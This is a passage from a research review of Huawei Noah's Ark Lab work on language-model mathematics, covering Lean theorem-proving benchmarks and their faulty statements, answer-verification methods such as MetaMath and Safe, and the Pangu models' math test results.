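GPT-4 failed even to prove that sin(107π) = 0. Sine repeats every 2π, so subtracting 53 × 2π = 106π leaves sin π, which is 0. In its first attempt, GPT-4 wrote that 107π − 106π = 54π. In its second, it wrote the correct equation, sin(107π) = sin π, but its proof relied on a lemma that doesn't exist, which it described in a comment as part of Lean's standard library.

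Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' "have" steps with those in the annotated school proofs. GPT-2 with PACT matched 45.4% of them and GPT-4 matched 0.26%. This comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because a correct step counts as wrong if it differs from the annotated one, and GPT-2 had trained on proofs in the same style.

### The first FIMO proofs, and what was wrong with them

*DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported the first proofs of FIMO problems. Its first author, Huajian Xin, had also co-written FIMO and LEGO-Prover. The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million formal statements with proofs, which the team generated automatically from competition problems. It proved four FIMO problems with 100 attempts each and a fifth with 4,096. GPT-4 again proved none.

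The paper prints two of the five proofs, and both depend on faulty statements. One is for a 2009 problem about a function f on the positive integers. The task is to show that f(x) = x if x, f(y) and f(y + f(x) − 1) are the side lengths of a triangle for all x and y. The Lean version also allows x = 0. No triangle has a side of length 0, so the assumption is contradictory. DeepSeek-Prover's proof uses this contradiction, from which any statement follows.

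The other problem, from 2016, is to find a fraction a/b between √n and √(n + 1) whose denominator is at most √n + 1. In the Lean version, the square roots and the division round down to whole numbers. For n = 2, a correct solution is 3/2, but the Lean version also accepts 1/1 because √2 and √3 both round down to 1. The same shortcut works for every n, and DeepSeek-Prover used it.

So at most three of the five proofs solve the intended problem. The faults could come from the original FIMO, which Liu and colleagues wrote for Lean 3, or from its conversion to the Lean 4 version that Xin and colleagues used for testing. When preparing their training data, Xin and colleagues discarded statements whose assumptions their model could prove contradictory, a check that would probably have caught the 2009 problem. In *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024)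 noticed the error in the 2009 problem. They also objected to the 2016 statement, but their description doesn't match the version that Xin and colleagues printed.

Faults like these are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five other Lean test sets, including miniF2F. The checks gave 4,833 warnings, some about the same problem in different versions. In 398 cases, the checks proved that something was wrong, for instance by finding a counterexample.

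In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) from Peking University and Huawei converted all 149 FIMO statements to Lean 4 and corrected about 20 of them, far more than the "very small number" expected in 2023. Liu was also the first author of the 2023 paper. A common mistake was to ignore whether a maximum or minimum could be reached. With 32 attempts per problem, newer provers did much worse on FIMO than on miniF2F.

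| Prover | miniF2F test (of 244) | FIMO (of 149) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 122 | 1 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 141 | 2 |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 168 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 201 | 1 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 215 | 4 |

The team also removed the answers from the 70 FIMO problems that had originally asked for one. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model, found 43 of the 70 answers working in ordinary language, but Goedel-Prover-V2 failed to prove any of them correct in Lean.

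Few other groups use FIMO, probably in part because it had no public Lean 4 version before this. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (October 2026) lists it among the competition test sets but uses a newer set for its olympiad tests. TRIGO is also in Lean 3, and there seem to be no new results on it from 2025 or 2026.

### Olympiad problems in Lean in 2026

The newer test set is Lean-IMO-Bench, which Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LEAP*. It has 60 problems in algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) first published them in ordinary language, and Lean experts translated them by hand. The 30 problems in the Basic set are mostly rephrased versions of existing ones. The 30 in the Advanced set include 18 new problems by IMO medallists, according to the 2025 paper.

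LEAP is a Google prover built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model with no special training for Lean. It drafts a proof in ordinary language, translates it into Lean, and revises it in response to error messages. If that fails, it splits the theorem into lemmas and, like POETRY, confirms that the theorem follows from the lemmas before proving them. The model also checks whether the lemmas make the problem easier.

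| Prover | Basic set | Advanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Aristotle, two runs | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, two runs | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP, two runs | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved all 30 algebra and number theory problems, the two subjects that FIMO covers. Goedel-Prover-V2, which had the best FIMO score, solved 3 of the 60 problems here. The low FIMO scores therefore reflect the limits of models that write a whole proof in one go. LEAP would probably solve many FIMO problems, although nobody seems to have published such a test. LEAP also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam Competition, as two other systems had.

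Kung and colleagues provide better evidence than the FIMO paper that feedback helps. On the Basic set, Gemini solved 36.6% of the problems in a single attempt with up to 20 rounds of corrections, compared with 20.0% in 128 separate attempts, so more tries can't explain the gain. But feedback seems to help only models that can use it, because Goedel-Prover-V2 solved fewer problems with corrections (6.6%) than with separate attempts (10.0%).

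LEAP also stores lemmas so different attempts at the same theorem can share them. It solved 25 Basic and 17 Advanced problems with sharing, compared with 22 and 12 without it. The samples are small, but reuse within one theorem looks more promising than the reuse across theorems that LEGO-Prover attempted.

LEAP did worst on geometry, solving 2 of 14 problems. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a prover that turns parts of a geometry problem into polynomial equations. It proved 12 of the same 14 statements and found counterexamples to the other two, even though experts had checked them by hand. Both were provable once repaired. MechGeo can also translate problems itself, but 14 of its 43 translations of past IMO geometry problems were false. Lean-checked counterexamples exposed these errors, and FIMO's translation process had no such check. Between them, LEAP and MechGeo have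 proved every problem in Lean-IMO-Bench except six combinatorics problems in the Advanced set.

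## What has the lab learned about mathematics written in ordinary language?

In most work on mathematics with language models, the model writes a solution in ordinary language, without a proof assistant, and a program compares the final answer with an answer key. Nothing checks the steps, so a model gets full credit for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Outside a test there is no answer key, and a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one.

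Two test sets dominated this work in 2023. GSM8K has about 8,800 school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and MATH has 12,500 harder problems from high school competitions. Each comes with its own training questions.

### More training questions from the same textbook

In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) turned the roughly 15,000 training questions in GSM8K and MATH into 395,000 training examples, using GPT-3.5 for most of the writing. Four of the ten authors worked at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab.

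Suppose a question asks how many pens are in a shop's 5 boxes of 4 pens. The answer is 5 × 4 = 20. GPT-3.5 can write several solutions to this question, or reword it and solve the new version. It can also solve a backward question, which replaces the 5 with x, gives the total of 20, and asks for x. The solution is then 4x = 20, so x = 5. In each case the right answer is known in advance, and a program discards every solution that ends in a different number.

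The finished dataset has 155,000 extra solutions, 130,000 reworded questions and 110,000 backward questions. Yu and colleagues used it to train LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. WizardMath, also built on LLaMA-2, was the best earlier open model at both sizes in the table.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| WizardMath, 7 billion parameters | 54.9% | 10.7% |
| MetaMath, 7 billion parameters | 66.5% | 19.8% |
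| WizardMath, 70 billion parameters | 81.6% | 22.7% |
| MetaMath, 70 billion parameters | 82.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 42.5% |

On GSM8K, the gain was large for the small model and slight for the large one, but the team was short of computing power and had to train the large model with a method that needed less of it.

Much of the improvement came from imitating GPT-3.5. When Yu and colleagues trained the small model on GSM8K questions alone, it scored 41.6% with the original solutions and 59.6% with GPT-3.5's extra solutions. Adding reworded questions raised the score to 60.6%, and then adding backward questions raised it to 64.4%. The backward questions did more than increase the amount of data. Once the model had 80,000 extra solutions, adding another 20,000 improved its score by only 0.1 points, whereas adding 20,000 backward questions improved it by 2.3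 or 2.6 points, depending on how they were worded.

Even solutions with wrong answers were useful for training. One question asks how many 4-ounce hamburgers a contestant must eat to beat a record of 84 ounces. GPT-3.5 divided 84 by 4 and answered 21, which only ties the record. Training on 7,473 solutions with wrong answers gave 43.6% accuracy, slightly better than the same number of original solutions, while correct GPT-3.5 solutions gave 52.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions still contained many correct steps. Some solutions with correct answers probably contained wrong steps, since the program checked only the final number.

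### Checking an answer by working backwards

A month before *MetaMath*, several of the same researchers used backward questions to check answers without an answer key. The usual method was majority voting, in which researchers ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

*Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a problem that asks for the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. The correct answer is 21 (21 + 23 + 25 = 69), but the model answered 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and 21 in the other 16. The method then hides the 69 and asks what the sum would be for each answer. For 23, all ten replies were 75 (23 + 25 + 27). For 21, all ten were 69, matching the original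 problem.

The method scores each candidate answer $a$ by combining its share of the original votes, $F(a)$, with its share of the successful backward attempts, $B(a)$:

$$\text{score}(a)\propto\sqrt{F(a)\,B(a)}$$

Here 21 scores √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63 and 23 scores practically 0, so the minority answer wins.

The check is better at catching slips than misunderstandings. In the example, 23 is the middle number, so a model that consistently took "smallest" to mean "middle" would get from 23 back to 69, and the wrong answer would pass. In the experiments, the model recovered the hidden number only about twice as often from correct answers as from wrong ones.

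Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of word problems, including GSM8K. Compared with majority voting, it raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% with text-davinci-003 (an OpenAI model from 2022), from 86.0% to 87.0% with GPT-3.5, and from 91.6% to 91.9% with GPT-4. Majority voting with GPT-3.5 failed on 505 questions. On 211 of these, none of the model's attempts was right, so no method of choosing among the attempts could have helped. The backward check reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

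The method also needs many more queries. Each candidate answer takes eight backward attempts for every number in the question, so a question with three numbers and two candidates takes 48 queries on top of the original ten. Still, using those queries for more votes would probably not have closed the gap, because the accuracy of majority voting had already levelled off.

*Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to revise answers that takes much less computation. The method asks the model a question, then repeats it with a hint that the answer is near the one the model just gave, stopping when two answers in a row agree. With GPT-3.5 this took 2.2 queries per question on average. The April 2023 preprint lists only universities, so it is not formally a paper from the lab, but two of its five authors, Zhengying Liu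 and Zhenguo Li, appear under the lab in *MetaMath*.

Agreement is weak evidence, because the hint itself may lead the model to repeat a mistake. The prompt therefore includes examples in which the hint is wrong and the solution ignores it. On GSM8K, the method raised text-davinci-003 from 67.0% to 71.6%, but only to 68.6% when all the hints in the examples were correct. GPT-4 improved from 50.4% to 53.9% on MATH and from 94.9% to 95.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. (The abstract gives the GSM8K gain as 92% to 95.5%, but the 92% is an earlier record obtained with a different prompt.)

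### Proving single steps in Lean

None of these methods examines the steps of a solution. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with Lean, and so connects the lab's work on ordinary language with its work on formal proof. Five of the ten authors were at the lab, and the first author, Chengwu Liu, had also led the work on FIMO.

*Safe* divides each of five solutions to a problem into steps. For each step, GPT-4o writes a Lean statement that would justify it, with the earlier facts as assumptions and the new claim as the goal. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Single steps are usually much easier to prove than whole competition problems, and the prover succeeded on 81% of the statements in a large sample.

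Each step has one of four outcomes: it needed no check, GPT-4o failed to translate it, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found none. A very small neural network scores the solution from its sequence of outcomes. *Safe* multiplies this score by one from a reward model, which estimates from the ordinary text whether the steps so far are likely to lead to the right answer, roughly as DT-Solver's value function does for proof states. It then chooses the solution with the highest product.

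One of the paper's examples shows what Lean does and doesn't check. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives its original price as $36. GPT-4o's statement assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and the prover shows that the original price must be 14.40 / 0.4 = 36. Lean verifies this arithmetic, but it doesn't check the step from "60% off" to 0.4, where a pupil might well go wrong, because that step is in the assumptions.

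The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH test problems, for different ways of choosing among the five solutions.

| Method of choosing | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeekMath 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 50.5% | 39.3% | 78.9% |
| Lean checks alone | 55.1% | 48.2% | 78.9% |
| Best single reward model | 58.1% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6% | 50.1% | 79.8% |
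| *Safe* | 60.0% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| Perfect choice | 70.8% | 62.6% | 87.8% |

The Lean checks alone do worse than the best reward model, so they help by adding a different kind of evidence, though the benefit is modest. Any two scorers may correct each other's mistakes, so the fairest comparison is with a pair of reward models. *Safe* outperforms such pairs by 0.4 to 2.3 points, or 2 to 12 problems out of 500.

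The main weakness is noise. In the sample, GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of 43,652 steps, which is 70.6% (the paper reports 72.2%). When Liu and colleagues had another model compare these statements with the original steps, it rated about 19% of them a poor match. A failed proof may therefore mean the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover wasn't good enough. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of those without one, so a proof is some evidence that a solution is right but far from conclusive.

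*Safe* also needs roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a reward model. Liu and colleagues found that the extra queries were worthwhile for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but that for the weaker Llama 3 it may be better to generate more solutions and score them with fewer queries. On GSM8K there was little to gain, because GPT-4o already solved 95.0% of the problems in one attempt and the scoring network had too few wrong solutions to learn from.

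### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei's large language models are called Pangu. In April 2025, *Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) presented a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The report doesn't mention Noah's Ark Lab, but its core contributors include Yichun Yin and Yasheng Wang, who are listed under the lab in *Safe*. So researchers from the lab had a leading part in the model, although the report doesn't list individual roles.

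The team began training the model for reasoning before fine-tuning. After 12 trillion tokens (word fragments) of mostly general text, they trained it on 0.8 trillion tokens that were 28% mathematics and 37% code, and on a final 0.4 trillion that included questions with short and long worked solutions. They then fine-tuned it on example answers, about six-sevenths of them to reasoning tasks, and used reinforcement learning to reward good final results. As with *MetaMath*, the reward did not depend on whether each step was valid.

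The team tested it on MATH-500 and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.0% | 83.1% |
| Hunyuan-T1 | 79.8% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Pangu Ultra | 80.8% | 97.4% |

Pangu Ultra scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1, the leading open reasoning model in the comparison. A one-point lead on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, is less than a third of a problem, and 0.1 points on MATH-500 is half a problem. The models trained to reason at length scored far higher than the other two. The team credits the 0.8 trillion tokens of reasoning data for Pangu Ultra's advantage over models like Qwen2.5-72B, but did not test the data's effect separately. Before fine-tuning, the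 model solved 62.5% of MATH, only 8 points more than Qwen's base model, so the later training probably mattered at least as much.

Both tests had limited value even then. A score of 97.4% on MATH-500 leaves only 13 problems unsolved. MATH had been public since 2021 and the AIME problems for more than a year, so either could have been in the training data, and the report describes no check for this. The team knew of the risk, because it used an altered version of another test to reduce it. The report also contains an odd result on RACE-High, a reading test, where Pangu Ultra's base model scored 97.0% and none of the three other base models scored above 56.8%. A different scoring method could explain the gap, but so could training data very similar to the test.

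The newest large model in the series is openPangu-2.0-Pro, which Huawei released on July 31, 2026. It has 505 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them at a time. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) that the reasoning stage of its training grew to 8 trillion tokens, ten times as many as for Pangu Ultra. Huawei then trained separate specialist models for reasoning, general questions, agent tasks and code, and combined their abilities in one model. Its technical report calls its results on reasoning tests strong but includes no other company's models, so it doesn't show how openPangu compares with the leading models of mid-2026. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei released the code for all the main stages of training in September, so other researchers can study the method.

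Huawei's Xiaoyi competition agent scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and was the first AI agent to get full marks there, according to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), an article on the technology site IT168. The agent turns each problem into a formal representation, reviews its intermediate results, and can use algebra and geometry tools. Huawei built it for contests, and the article credits neither Pangu nor Noah's Ark Lab. The result is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a high score on AIME 2024, because the problems were new and olympiad marks depend on a complete written proof.
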